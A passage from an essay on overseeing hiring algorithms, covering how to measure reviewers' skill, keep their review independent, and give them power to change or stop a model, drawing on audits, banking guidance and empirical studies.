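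Campion doubts that all this requires new staff. He thinks that if an employer buys its model, its own people need only ask the right questions and understand the answers at a basic level, and a consultant can quickly check the vendor's documents, the technical details and the job requirements. Kirczenow's standard is much higher, partly because they have different work in mind. A consultant who reads documents for a few days could discover that a vendor tested its model on the same people whose data went into building it. Designing new tests for a complicated model and interpreting the results takes someone with skills closer to the developers'. Campion, who favours wider use of machine learning in hiring, gives no figures on how many faults such short reviews find.

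### Ability and willingness to object

An employer cannot measure a reviewer's competence by counting objections, because someone who objects to everything will catch every fault. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception and judgement, treats the ability to tell faulty from sound and the willingness to object as separate. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs, calling the ability *sensitivity* and the tendency to report errors *response bias*.

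Suppose an employer prepares 200 test cases, each with a ranker's documents and results, and plants a fault in 100 of them. A reviewer's *hit rate* is the share of faulty cases she objects to, and her *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound cases she objects to. Her sensitivity is

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

In this formula, *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. (The two-proportion *z* for comparing selection rates is a different calculation.) A *d′* of 0 means that she cannot tell faulty cases from sound ones. The *criterion* is the amount of evidence she wants before she objects, and a common measure of it is

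*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

A positive *c* means that she is reluctant to object, and a negative one that she objects readily.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 60% | 20% | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Reviewer B | 40% | 9% | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| A after a course that makes her more suspicious | 80% | 40% | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| A after a course that makes her more discerning | 80% | 20% | 1.7 | 0.0 |

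Reviewer B finds a third fewer faults than Reviewer A but is just as good at telling faulty cases from sound ones. He wants more evidence before he objects. A statistics course would not address that reluctance, which may have more to do with what happens to him when he is wrong.

Reviewer B may even look better than Reviewer A. If one real case in ten contains a fault, then in 1,000 cases Reviewer A raises 60 justified objections and 180 unjustified ones, so 25 per cent of her objections are justified. Reviewer B raises 40 justified objections and about 80 unjustified ones, so 33 per cent of his are justified. A manager who sees only the objections, and not the 60 faults Reviewer B missed, will probably prefer him.

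The two courses in the table raise Reviewer A's hit rate by the same amount, but only one makes her more competent. An employer that tests its staff only on faulty cases cannot tell the two kinds of course apart.

*d′* is an imperfect measure of competence. The formula assumes that the strength of the evidence follows a normal curve for faulty cases and another of equal width for sound ones. With only ten cases of each kind, a 95 per cent confidence interval for Reviewer A's *d′* would run from about 0 to 2.3, too wide to distinguish an expert from someone who is guessing. The employer also has to know which cases are faulty, which is easy if it planted the faults, but people may disagree about whether a real model is unfair. *d′* also counts every fault equally, so the employer has to test separately whether a reviewer can judge how serious a fault is, perhaps by asking her to rank the planted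 faults by the harm they would do.

Factors other than a lack of knowledge can also cause a low score. *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists poorly designed interfaces, too little time, and lapses of attention or motivation among the things that stop overseers from noticing signs of trouble.

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe the choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and empirical tests, which take far more resources. Checking whether a reviewer has a certificate in AI belongs on a checklist, while planting faults to see whether she finds them is an empirical test.

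### Developers and recruiters who corrected each other

Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, in *When the Machine Meets the Expert*, followed developers for two years as they built a machine-learning system for hiring at a large international organisation. The developers first aimed to get recruitment experts "out the loop". They went back and forth between excluding the experts' knowledge from the system and including it, and ended up with a practice that combined that knowledge with machine learning. Working closely with the technology made people reflect on how they knew what they claimed to know.

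An earlier paper, *Hiring Algorithms* (van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2019), shows in more detail how people correct each other's assumptions, and how they can fail to. It draws on 726 hours of observation over seven months at a multinational it calls MultiCo, where more than 10,000 people a year applied for 100 trainee jobs. MultiCo had bought a system that measured applicants' traits with computer games. MultiCo's own AI team then built an algorithm that scored applicants by how closely they resembled the company's top performers.

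In the pilot, more than 350 trainee candidates and 40 top performers took the assessments. The results called the recruitment side's assumptions into question. They suggested that MultiCo's assessors tended to choose extraverts, although its top performers were less extraverted than the average employee. The human-resources (HR) team had already removed CVs from selection events and trained managers to avoid unconscious bias, but neither measure would have exposed a preference for extraverts.

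The recruiters, in turn, found a problem with the fixed cut-off that the AI team had calculated so that everyone would face the same standard. They could demand a match of at least 85 per cent for a popular management programme in Germany, but not for a British supply programme that attracted fewer applicants. They began making exceptions, and the HR manager asked the AI team for cut-offs that took these differences into account.

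People at MultiCo also accepted some weak evidence. The system assessed over 150 skills and traits, enough for chance alone to produce seven or eight "significant" differences between top performers and other employees. The finding about extraversion may have been real, but it supported what HR managers already believed, and they presented it at every final selection panel as an example of bias. Later, an HR professional noticed that an applicant the algorithm would have rejected had received an offer, and concluded from this one case that success was unpredictable.

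A senior manager who was assessing candidates raised one of the best objections, asking whether the system would reduce diversity by hiring "more of the same profile". This is a serious criticism of any model that rewards resemblance to 40 people, and making it required no knowledge of machine learning.

In spring 2019 the two teams found that human assessors had turned down applicants with match scores of 92 per cent. The HR manager questioned whether the AI assessment worked, while the manager of the AI team questioned the human assessment. Nobody could tell from the disagreement alone which assessment was wrong. To find out, MultiCo would have had to hire some of the applicants on whom the assessments disagreed and compare their later work. A specialist in personnel selection would probably have suggested this.

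MultiCo had accidentally begun to do this when its recruiters let one group of applicants through without using the algorithm. The AI team's manager objected that this contaminated her data. It did spoil her comparison of hiring before and after the algorithm was introduced, but it could also have provided some of the outcomes that are normally missing because the algorithm screens applicants out.

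These findings come from one company, and Van den Broek and colleagues describe them as preliminary. Still, the findings suggest that putting recruiters and data scientists in the same meeting is not enough if nobody there knows what evidence would settle the question.

### HR experience and training

Recent experiments on AI-assisted hiring give little reason to assume that HR experience makes people good at finding a model's faults. In the University of Washington's 2025 experiment, people with hiring experience followed biased recommendations about as closely as people without it. European professionals in another experiment also followed a model that favoured men, but this is weaker evidence about competence because the fault was already shown on their screens.

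Campion is more optimistic, writing that an employer's selection staff probably already have most of the necessary knowledge or can easily acquire it. This is his professional judgement rather than a measurement. It may be right about the people he has in mind, who include selection researchers at large organisations, but it is less plausible for a recruiter trained in interviewing and employment contracts.

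Sterz and colleagues report that training can improve people's ability to oversee AI systems, but that its benefits seem inconsistent. One possible reason is that some courses mainly teach suspicion, which leads people to flag more real faults but also more false ones. The implicit-association test in the University of Washington experiment may have had a somewhat similar effect, since it did not seem to help people resist a biased model.

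These experiments tested people who were choosing between candidates. A reviewer with 1,800 scores, a spreadsheet and two weeks has a different job, and training might help her much more because she can learn specific procedures, such as recalculating every impact ratio after a change. An employer could test this by having its staff review models with planted faults before and after a course. The tests should include sound models, to show whether the course only made staff more suspicious, and some kinds of fault that the course did not cover.

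### Opaque language models

A more radical objection is that nobody is competent to challenge a large language model. Nobody can follow how its billions of numerical parameters turn a CV into a rating of 72, the argument goes, and nobody can find faults in a process they do not understand. The most an employer could do would be to appoint someone who appears qualified.

The argument is weak where it claims that finding faults requires understanding the process. Kirczenow argues that being able to explain how a model reached a decision is neither necessary nor sufficient for testing whether it is robust or fair. The stability tests described earlier, for example, require no knowledge of the software's internals. Under the FDIC's version of the 2011 guidance, testing included observing a model's behaviour over a range of inputs, some of them extreme, to find where it became unreliable. Understanding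 a model also does not guarantee that it is good, since a points system that anyone can read may still award points for the wrong things.

A reviewer does not need to judge applicants better than a model does to find its faults. She might be bad at picking customer-service agents and still discover that the same CV scores 60 as a PDF and 75 as plain text. This answers a related worry about employers who buy these systems because they expect them to judge applicants better than people do, and then ask people to oversee them, which Sterz and colleagues call ironic.

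Campion goes further and argues that the "black box" problem is exaggerated. He thinks an HR manager could understand a model that counts words and phrases in a couple of hours, even if it has thousands of variables. He adds that even neural networks can produce descriptions of the features they score and their weights. But those descriptions are summaries made to explain the model, so a reviewer still has to check that they match its behaviour. The same applies to the reasons a language model writes beside its rating. If the reasons mention a gap in employment, the reviewer can fill the gap and see whether the rating goes up.

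One limit of testing a model's behaviour is that a reviewer can try only so many inputs. She cannot try every combination of features, since just 20 yes-or-no facts about an applicant can combine in over a million ways. If she checks 300 randomly chosen CVs and finds no serious errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 per cent (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval), or 100 people among 10,000 applicants. That estimate holds only for applicants like those she sampled. Kirczenow makes a similar point about the common practice of testing a model on data held back from its development, which shows only that the model works on similar data.

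A reviewer also has to think of a fault before she can test for it. In a points system, she would see "months out of work" in the list of inputs even if she had never considered that employment breaks might matter. A language model has no such list, so she will probably find the problem only if she already suspects it and compares CVs with and without breaks. Her suspicions come mostly from knowing the job and the people who apply for it. Campion's ranking of selection knowledge above machine learning may therefore apply even more to opaque models than to simple ones.

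Even when a test reveals a problem, the cause may remain unclear. Removing an employment break from a CV also changes its dates and perhaps its length, and any of these changes might have affected the rating. Testing more versions of the CV can narrow down the cause. But if the employer then instructs the model to ignore employment breaks, the reviewer can confirm only that the instruction works on the CVs she tries. None of these tests can show whether the ratings are valid.

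No reviewer, however skilled, can answer every question about a language model. A competent reviewer also recognises which questions she can't answer and recommends a use that doesn't depend on the answers. In 2011, bank supervisors suggested handling the risk that remains after validation by limiting a model's use and supplementing its results with other information. If a language model reads CVs, she might recommend that it summarise applications for recruiters but reject nobody, and that recruiters check the summaries against the CVs.

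## Independence from those who build, sell and use the model

A reviewer who can find a ranker's faults may still have a reason to overlook them. An independent reviewer has no stake in whether the employer approves the model. In the FDIC's version of the 2011 guidance, bank supervisors wrote that the people who validate a model should generally not be responsible for developing or using it.

The people who build, sell and use a hiring model each have a different stake in it. Developers are attached to their own design and tend to repeat its assumptions when they test it. The vendor wants to keep the contract. Without the ranker, the recruitment department would have to read 1,000 CVs, and its head may have promised the board savings. A reviewer can be independent of one group but not another. For example, a consultant whom the vendor recommends owes nothing to the recruitment department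 but may hope for more recommendations.

### Forms of independence

Suppose the travel company's head of recruitment chose its ranker and now asks a member of her team who had no part in the purchase to review it. The reviewer and the buyer are then different people, which might have been enough at the insurer, where the reviewer had designed the faulty feature herself. But the head of recruitment still writes her colleague's appraisal, and he knows that she argued for the ranker, so he may be reluctant to criticise it.

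If the reviewer reports to the finance director instead of the head of recruitment, the head of recruitment no longer controls his appraisal, but she may still control his funding. When a review comes out of the recruitment budget, she can approve two days of work instead of ten, or decline to pay the vendor for the data he needs. A separate budget prevents that, though he still works for a company that benefits from cheap shortlists.

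An outside auditor has no career to protect inside the company but usually wants to be hired again. Brookings argues that auditors often depend financially on the companies they audit, and that which auditors survive will depend on whether they can sell their services. Researchers therefore distinguish second-party auditors, who work under contract to the company, from third-party auditors, who have no such contract. The AI Now Institute considers this distinction helpful for tracking the incentives involved. An employee with a secure job and her own budget may well be more independent than a consultant with one large client.

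### A separate validation unit

Sonderling and Gavoor propose a validation department with its own staff and reporting line. According to Donoho's summary for Duane Morris, the department would be separate from human resources and in-house developers and led by a chief risk officer or chief model risk officer.

At the travel company, the head of recruitment could give such a unit information and dispute its findings, but she could not decide what it tests or rewrite its report. The unit would also see all the company's hiring models, so it might notice a shared weakness that people who each look after one tool could easily miss.

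The proposal fits a bank better than it fits most employers. A large bank has enough models to keep a validation department busy, whereas an employer may have three hiring models and review each once a year. The employer's specialists would have little to do and would lose practice, unless they also reviewed the software that sets pay or shifts. A chief risk officer is also used to thinking about risks to the company, so putting the unit in that office does nothing by itself for rejected applicants.

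When the employer buys its ranker, the unit also has to be independent of the vendor. The vendor isn't on the organisation chart, so the employer needs separate rules for it. For instance, the employer could stop the vendor from choosing the test data and have reviewers declare any past work for the vendor.

### Three lines of defence

Many companies divide the control of risk among *three lines of defence*. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) examines how AI developers might adopt this arrangement. In its account, the first line consists of the people who provide a product or service and manage the risks that come with it. The second line supports them with expertise, and also monitors and challenges them. Both lines belong to management. The third line is internal audit, which reports to the board and gives it independent assurance.

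For a hiring model, the developers and recruiters would be the first line. They would check that the software reads CVs correctly, record overrides and report any change the vendor makes. The validation unit would be the second line and would test impact ratios, stability and validity. Internal audit would check whether the unit ran those tests on time, whether anyone acted on the results and whether the reviewers were free to report what they found, but it would not repeat the tests.

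Under the 2011 guidance, internal auditors were to evaluate the validators' objectivity, competence and standing. Auditors who had done validation themselves were to take no part in that evaluation. The hospital group in the earlier example took its reviewers from internal audit, so it may have had nobody left to notice that those reviewers misunderstood the ranker.

Schuett reports many criticisms of the three lines of defense model. Companies have tended to reward the first line for profit over caution; the equivalent in recruitment is rewarding staff for filling vacancies quickly. People in the second line are often too close to those they oversee and adopt their attitudes, and many lack the skill to challenge them. Internal audit is only as good as the people in it. Critics also say that extra layers are expensive and create a false sense of security, because each line can assume that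 another has found the problem.

Another criticism is that the second line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. This could easily happen with a hiring model, for example if the recruitment department sends the validation unit only the shortlist.

The second line's duties to advise and to review can also conflict. An analyst who helps recruiters choose a cut-off and later reviews the ranker is reviewing his own advice.

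There is little evidence that the arrangement reduces risk. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75 per cent of those who knew of it said their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it lowers risk. The nearest evidence concerns internal audit alone. In one survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. The survey was small, and the perceived fall may not reflect a real one.

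Schuett still thinks the arrangement can plausibly work and advises companies to ask how to implement it well. An employer that follows his advice has to look at what the people in each line actually do, which is the approach bank supervisors eventually took too.

### The dispute over structure

The 2011 and 2026 guidance both treat how a review is done as more important than where it sits in the organisation. But the 2011 text kept separation from developers and users as the default. In 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC dropped that default and asked only for a rigorous review by people independent enough to stay objective.

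There is a good case for the newer position. Moving a reviewer to another department need not change anything about the review. Careful tests reveal faults, and the reviewer at the logistics firm missed one even though he was fully independent. Separation also costs money that a company could spend on better tests.

Someone has to judge whether a review was rigorous. A reviewer who wants the ranker to pass can run forty careful tests and leave out the one whose result would embarrass his manager, and his report will still look more thorough than most. Readers can check the tests in a report, but they need expertise to notice a missing one. Having the head of recruitment judge the review therefore gives the employer no added protection.

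Self-assessment is weak evidence of independence. In a survey that ProSight, a financial industry association, conducted before the 2026 guidance came out, more than half of the respondents rated their institutions highly on whether model risk staff were independent enough to challenge the business. Those ratings may be accurate, but people whose independence is in doubt would probably give the same ones.

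An employer can also check the structure of a review in advance. It knows before the review starts who appraises the reviewer and who pays for the work, but it learns whether the review was rigorous only afterwards, perhaps after the ranker has rejected thousands of people. Bank examiners may later check a bank's review, but most employers have nobody who will check theirs, so the 2026 position is weaker in hiring than in banking. An employer would do better to keep the 2011 default and depart from it only when it has a specific replacement, such as an outsider who repeats a sample of the tests.

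### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Some of the best evidence on auditors' independence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required certain industrial plants to have private firms audit their pollution. The plants chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that tested a different system.

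The researchers randomly selected a group of plants, assigned auditors to them at random and paid the auditors from a central pool. Other technical staff repeated the measurements at some of the plants, which is known as back-checking. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their reports were.

Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, though the true level was often above it. Under the new one, auditors reported more truthfully and wrongly cleared far fewer plants. The plants then reduced their pollution.

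Random assignment and central payment made auditors more independent, because plants could no longer pick a lenient auditor or drop a strict one. Back-checks and payment for accuracy gave auditors an incentive to be careful. The researchers introduced these measures together, so the overall result does not show the effect of independence alone.

The power to choose an auditor can distort results even if every auditor is honest. Suppose that any one auditor has a 20 per cent chance of missing a serious fault in a ranker, and that auditors make their mistakes independently. If someone assigns the employer one auditor, it has a 20 per cent chance of an undeserved clean report. If it can commission five audits in private and publish the best, its chance is

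1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

or about two in three. Few employers would pay for five full audits, but they can get a similar effect more cheaply by asking several auditors about their methods and hiring the one with the least demanding approach. Methods certainly differ. According to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022), one vendor had computer scientists test its engineering, another hired consultancies to assess bias and validity, and a third had an outside company look for problematic language in its chatbot. All three called the result an AI audit.

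Some of the Gujarat system would carry over to hiring. A second auditor with the same applicant records can recalculate an impact ratio, much as a second technician can remeasure a chimney's emissions. Back-checks would be less decisive on whether an input is job-related, since two honest experts may disagree. The effect on behavior is the least certain to carry over. Pollution fell in Gujarat under a regulator that read the reports and could punish the plants, whereas an employer may receive a truthful report about its ranker and face no consequences.

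### The pymetrics audit

Hiring has no experiment like the one in Gujarat, but one audit is unusually well documented. Pymetrics sold a service that scored job applicants on how they played a set of computer games. In summer 2020, a team led by Christo Wilson of Northeastern University (not the Wilson of the University of Washington experiment) audited the software with the company's cooperation and funding. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) reports the results.

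The auditors thought about their independence more carefully than most. Pymetrics paid the university through a grant before it received any findings, so it could not make payment depend on a good result. The contract allowed the auditors to publish unfavourable results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem. The auditors kept their tests secret from Pymetrics and posted the contract and budget on *Algorithm Audits*, a page that Wilson maintains. The page also has his agreement not to work for the company's competitors, though that protected the company's secrets, not the audit.

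The auditors mainly wanted to know whether the software tested every model against the four-fifths rule before release, as Pymetrics claimed. They read the code, then tried to get a biased model past the tests by supplying manipulated data about a client's existing employees, but failed.

The auditors found that nothing in the software stopped a Pymetrics data scientist from skipping the tests and releasing a model anyway. Pymetrics relied on a checklist of over 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, and the auditors considered this reasonable protection. Review by a colleague at the same company is the weakest form of independence. The auditors concluded that Pymetrics had passed the audit, subject to its limits.

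The auditors had agreed not to question Pymetrics's choice of the four-fifths rule and not to test combinations of race and sex, such as Black women. They did not examine whether the games measured anything relevant to a job, which they said was beyond their abilities as computer scientists. A model with no validity could therefore pass the audit. Pymetrics itself drew the random sample of five recent client projects. The auditors watched an employee build and release a model, but they also assumed that the company had given them representative code and data, whereas Brookings advises auditors not to assume good faith.

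*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) calls the published paper a key example of conflicted research. It objects to the funding from Pymetrics, the agreed scope and the fact that four of the eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive.

*Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, the original audit report, was written by Wilson, Mislove and two colleagues, all at Northeastern. Pymetrics employees joined as co-authors for the later paper, which states that they did not alter the methods or results. This only partly answers the objection about authorship, because sharing authorship made the company a partner in presenting its own audit to the public.

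The objections about money and scope are harder to answer. Young and colleagues point to research on drug trials, where company-funded studies favour the funder more often, though their methods can be rigorous. The bias enters through choices such as which results to publish and how to interpret them. Paying auditors in advance keeps the company from bargaining over the verdict, but the company can still influence which questions they ask.

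The audit is fairly good evidence for its narrow finding that the standard software ran the fairness tests the company described, because secret tests and the right to publish make it unlikely that the auditors hid a failure. The audit is poor evidence that an employer should use the games. It is also weak evidence about other vendors, because a company that volunteers for an audit of a test it already runs has good reason to expect to pass.

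BABL AI, a commercial auditor, later examined the same product for New York City's bias audit law, which has its own definition of an independent auditor. Its *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) is addressed to Pymetrics and appears on the website of the media company Paramount. An employer that relies on such a summary should find out who paid for the audit and who set its scope, since the tool's seller may have done both.

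### Distance from the work

More independent reviewers tend to know less about the work. Supervisors told banks in 2011 to weigh the benefit of outside reviewers against their fees and the time they need to understand a bank's data and systems. In hiring, an outside reviewer may not know that the applicant database counts people who withdrew as "rejected", which could change what an impact ratio measures.

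Close contact also helps people find faults. At MultiCo, the multinational with the game-based assessment, recruiters and developers exposed each other's mistaken assumptions over months of working together. A reviewer who kept away from both groups would have learned much less. But close contact can also lead second-line staff to share the attitudes of the people they oversee.

The Northeastern auditors learned from Pymetrics without letting it shape their tests. They spent a day with its staff, watched demonstrations, read internal manuals and asked for technical help when they could not run the code. But they asked only general questions and did not explain why they wanted particular data. An employer can do the same by having recruiters explain the data and suggest what might be wrong, while the reviewer alone decides what to test and writes the conclusions.

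A reviewer who keeps her plans secret still cannot ask a recruiter whether a test makes sense, so she may spend two days on a pattern that any recruiter could have explained in a minute. Someone at the employer also has to understand her report. The supervisors wanted banks to name an employee who could evaluate an outside reviewer's work and make sure the bank dealt with the problems it found.

How independent a reviewer should be depends on the decision. Independence matters most before a purchase or renewal, when the recruitment department and the vendor both want the model approved. For monthly checks of selection rates, knowledge of the data probably matters more than independence, and recruitment staff can do these checks if an independent reviewer repeats a few.

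### An employer of 200 people

A company with 200 staff might fill 30 vacancies a year and have two people in human resources, so a validation department would be larger than the department it checks. Bank supervisors faced a similar problem with small banks. In 2011 they accepted that less complex banks could rely on vendors' models without employing technical developers, provided the banks chose models that suited their business.

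The company can still make its review independent in staffing, reporting and payment on a small scale. It could ask its finance manager, who neither chose the ranker nor uses it, to spend a few days a year reviewing it and report to the owner. She could calculate selection rates, submit the same CVs in different formats and put Jackson Lewis' questions to the vendor. She would need a consultant for anything more technical. She should choose the consultant herself, agree the scope without the vendor and pay before she sees the findings.

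Consultants may be hard to find. Rumman Chowdhury, who had founded an auditing company, estimated that only about 10 to 20 reputable firms reviewed algorithms, according to The Markup's *Can auditing eliminate bias from algorithms* (2021). The market has probably grown since then, but consultants are unlikely to prioritise a company this small.

A small employer also has too few applicants for a precise impact ratio. Greater independence would not fix this, but combining many employers' records would. Bommasani and Bana (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed 4 million applications processed by a single vendor's algorithms. About 26 per cent of applications from Black applicants, and 15 per cent of those from Asian applicants, were for positions with adverse impact against their group by American standards. A small employer could not have discovered this pattern from its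 own applicants.

Small employers that use the same vendor could therefore pay into a common fund for one reviewer, who would see all their records. An industry association could appoint the reviewer, so that no single employer could pick a lenient one or drop a strict one, much as in Gujarat. The members might still all prefer good news, and a mistake by the reviewer would affect all of them. The vendor might also refuse to cooperate.

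Before it arranges any of this, the company should work out whether it needs the ranker. If each of its 30 vacancies attracts 20 applicants, someone who spends three minutes on each CV can read them all in 30 hours a year, which may well be less than a proper review of the model would take. With 200 applicants per vacancy, the reading would take 300 hours, and a shared reviewer begins to seem worthwhile.

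## Influence to change or stop a model

The retailer's reviewer in the earlier example wrote a correct report, but it went into a file because the reviewer lacked influence. In the FDIC's version of the 2011 guidance, influence ensures that somebody acts on a model's problems. Bank supervisors wrote that it comes from explicit authority, stature within the organisation, and support from higher management.

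### Authority, stature and support

Explicit authority is written down, for example in a policy that no hiring model goes live without the reviewer's signature. A reviewer has informal stature when colleagues take her seriously because of her rank or because she has been right before. Support from senior management matters most when a dispute reaches the chief executive, who has to choose between the reviewer and a head of recruitment who needs to fill vacancies.

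The supervisors described influence as a combination of formal authority, stature and support from senior management. Each is fragile without the others. If the chief executive overrules a reviewer the first time she withholds her signature, everyone learns that the signature is a formality. A reviewer's stature is lost when she leaves, and support can disappear after a change of chief executive or a bad quarter.

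A right to be consulted is much weaker than influence. The difference shows when a reviewer objects and nobody does anything more. At the retailer, the ranker still launched for the Christmas season as planned. If the launch had required the reviewer's signature, it would have waited, and the head of recruitment would have had to persuade somebody. Consultation can still work when the reviewer has enough stature, but it depends on a listener who may want the model approved.

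In their 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC ask for reviewers with the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". The agencies dropped most of the 2011 detail about that influence, including the statement that risk-control staff should have authority to restrict a model's use, although the new wording sounds stronger. An employer that copied only the 2026 text would know the goal but not which powers to give its reviewer.

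### Powers over a hiring model

Five powers matter most for a hiring model. The examples use the travel company's ranker.

| Power | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block first use | The ranker stays off until the reviewer signs | Pressure to sign is greatest just before launch |
| Set conditions | Recruiters read every CV within 5 points of the cut-off | Somebody has to check that they do |
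| Suspend | Recruiters read all the CVs after the impact ratio for older applicants falls to 0.71 | The company needs another way to handle applications |
| Require retuning | The developer removes months out of work by a fixed date | Someone else has to do the work |
| Escalate | The reviewer takes a dispute to a board member | The board member may side with recruitment |

Reviewers with the same power to suspend a model can have very different amounts of influence, depending on how easily their employer could manage without it. The travel company receives about 150 applications a month, so at three minutes each its recruiters could read them all in under eight hours. A retailer with 10,000 applications before Christmas would need 500 hours, and its reviewer will find it hard to suspend the model in November. Keeping a simple points system ready as a substitute would make the threat to suspend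 the model more believable. In 2011 the supervisors wanted banks to have contingency plans in case a vendor's model became unavailable, and the same plan would help a reviewer who wants to switch a model off.

Blocking a model before its first use is usually less disruptive than suspending it later, because recruiters do not yet depend on it. Raising objections during development is better still. *Towards Self-Regulating AI* (Kurshan, Shen and Chen, 2020) describes banks where reviewers mostly see a model after it has been developed. If a committee then recommends a significant change, the developers make it and the whole review starts again, in a process that often takes close to a year.

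More vetoes do not necessarily mean more influence. Kurshan and colleagues describe reviews in which committees for risk, law, compliance and the business line can give conflicting recommendations, making it hard to tell who is accountable for the result. They were arguing for more automation, so they had a reason to emphasize the drawbacks of committees. Still, an employer can avoid the problem by naming one person to make the decision.

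That person shouldn't always be the reviewer. The hospital group's auditors had the board's support and used it to order a useless change. Someone senior should be able to overrule a reviewer, but only in writing, with reasons and by a deadline, so that ignoring her takes a deliberate act. The supervisors allowed something similar for exceptions. Control staff could let a bank use a model temporarily before normal validation, with a timetable for finishing the work and limits on use until then.

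### A record of models changed

Supervisors test influence by checking for a record of models changed after validation. This test is sensible because a policy may grant powers that nobody dares to use. But how much the record shows about influence depends on how many models were faulty before validation.

Suppose one model in five has a serious fault, and a good reviewer gets 80 per cent of such faults corrected. The chance that any one model is faulty and gets corrected is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. The chance that 30 models in a row go through unchanged is then

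(1 − 0.16)³⁰ ≈ 0.005

For a weak reviewer, who gets only 10 per cent of faults corrected, the chance of approving all 30 models without a change is (1 − 0.02)³⁰, or about 0.55. That is about 100 times more likely than with the good reviewer, so the employer should worry about such a record. But if only one model in 100 is faulty, the chance is about 0.79 for the good reviewer and 0.97 for the weak one, so the record is almost no help in telling them apart. The record is also uninformative when an employer has only three models, because even if one in five is faulty, the good reviewer would change none of the three about 59 per cent of the time.

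A list of changes may also be short because developers who know that a reviewer can block their model correct its faults before she sees it. The record would then be nearly empty when her influence was greatest. A long list can overstate a reviewer's influence if it consists of trivial changes that the developers were happy to make.

An employer learns more from a record of what the reviewer recommended for each finding, who decided, and when any change took effect. A reviewer whose 40 serious findings led to no changes probably lacks influence. If there are no findings, the problem may be competence or incentives, or there may be no problem. In the 2011 guidance, supervisors similarly thought one could judge the quality of validation partly by the problems that objective people identified and the actions management took.

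### Powerful risk officers and bank losses

The best-known evidence on whether influence matters concerns risk management at banks in general rather than the review of models. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 large American bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they built an index of how strong each company's risk management was, based on six facts. Four were about the chief risk officer: whether the company had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board's risk committee had an independent member with financial experience and whether it met more often than average.

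Ellul and Yerramilli measured *tail risk*, the average loss on a company's shares over its worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year, which was typically 4.7 per cent. Companies that scored one standard deviation higher on the index than others had tail risk about 5 per cent lower the following year. When a company's own score rose by the same amount over time, its tail risk was about 13 per cent lower the following year, which would take the typical loss from 4.7 to about 4.1 per cent. Companies that scored well before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns in 2007 and 2008.

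A cautious bank may both take fewer risks and give its risk officer a high rank, so the rank may not be what reduces the risk. Comparing a company with itself over time removes any permanent difference in caution, but not a change of attitude that affects both its risk-taking and the officer's rank. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to address this by using how much other companies of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000, and the link with lower tail risk remained. Their method assumes that those changes had no other connection with a company's later risk, which is hard to be sure of because companies of similar size often share the same kinds of business. They think that both explanations matter in practice and are very difficult to separate.

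The results also give employers little reason to think that a title and a salary will create influence. When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the risk officer's relative pay from the quality of the board's oversight, lower tail risk during the crisis was associated mainly with the board's oversight. Neither measure on its own had a significant link with tail risk when they compared each company with itself over time. Their pay figures were partly estimates, because companies had to disclose pay only for their top five executives and the risk officer was usually not among them. By 2008 every company in the sample had a chief risk officer or an equivalent, so having one was not enough to keep a bank out of trouble.

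The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American banking reform after the crisis, made a stricter test possible by requiring larger listed banks to have a risk committee on the board, and the largest to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that the law forced to make these changes with banks that had already made them, and with smaller banks just below the threshold for a committee. It found that the changes had no causal effect on risk. A summary by the same researchers, *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), reports 120 versions of the analysis. Risk fell significantly in 3 per cent of them, rose significantly in 14 per cent, and did not change significantly in the rest.

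Balasubramanyan and colleagues point out that the studies are compatible, because Ellul and Yerramilli measured how strong the risk function was, while their own study measured only whether it existed. *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* reports a similar split. Banks that had set up risk committees voluntarily had lower risk, especially where the committees had more expertise, while banks that the law forced to adopt them saw no reduction. The voluntary adopters may simply have been more careful banks, but another plausible reading is that a law can make a company fill a post without making anyone listen to the person in it. An employer that appoints a head of model risk to satisfy a policy could easily see no reduction in risk either.

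### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

JPMorgan Chase had reviewers, a risk committee and risk limits in 2012, but still lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives. Its Chief Investment Office made the trades, and one of the limits on them used *value at risk* (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. If a bank's daily VaR at the 95 per cent level is $100 million, it expects to lose more than that on about one trading day in 20.

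In January 2012 the office exceeded its VaR limit four days in a row, according to the case study *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*. On 30 January it switched to a new VaR model, which appeared to immediately halve the figure and brought the office back towards its limit without anyone selling a position.

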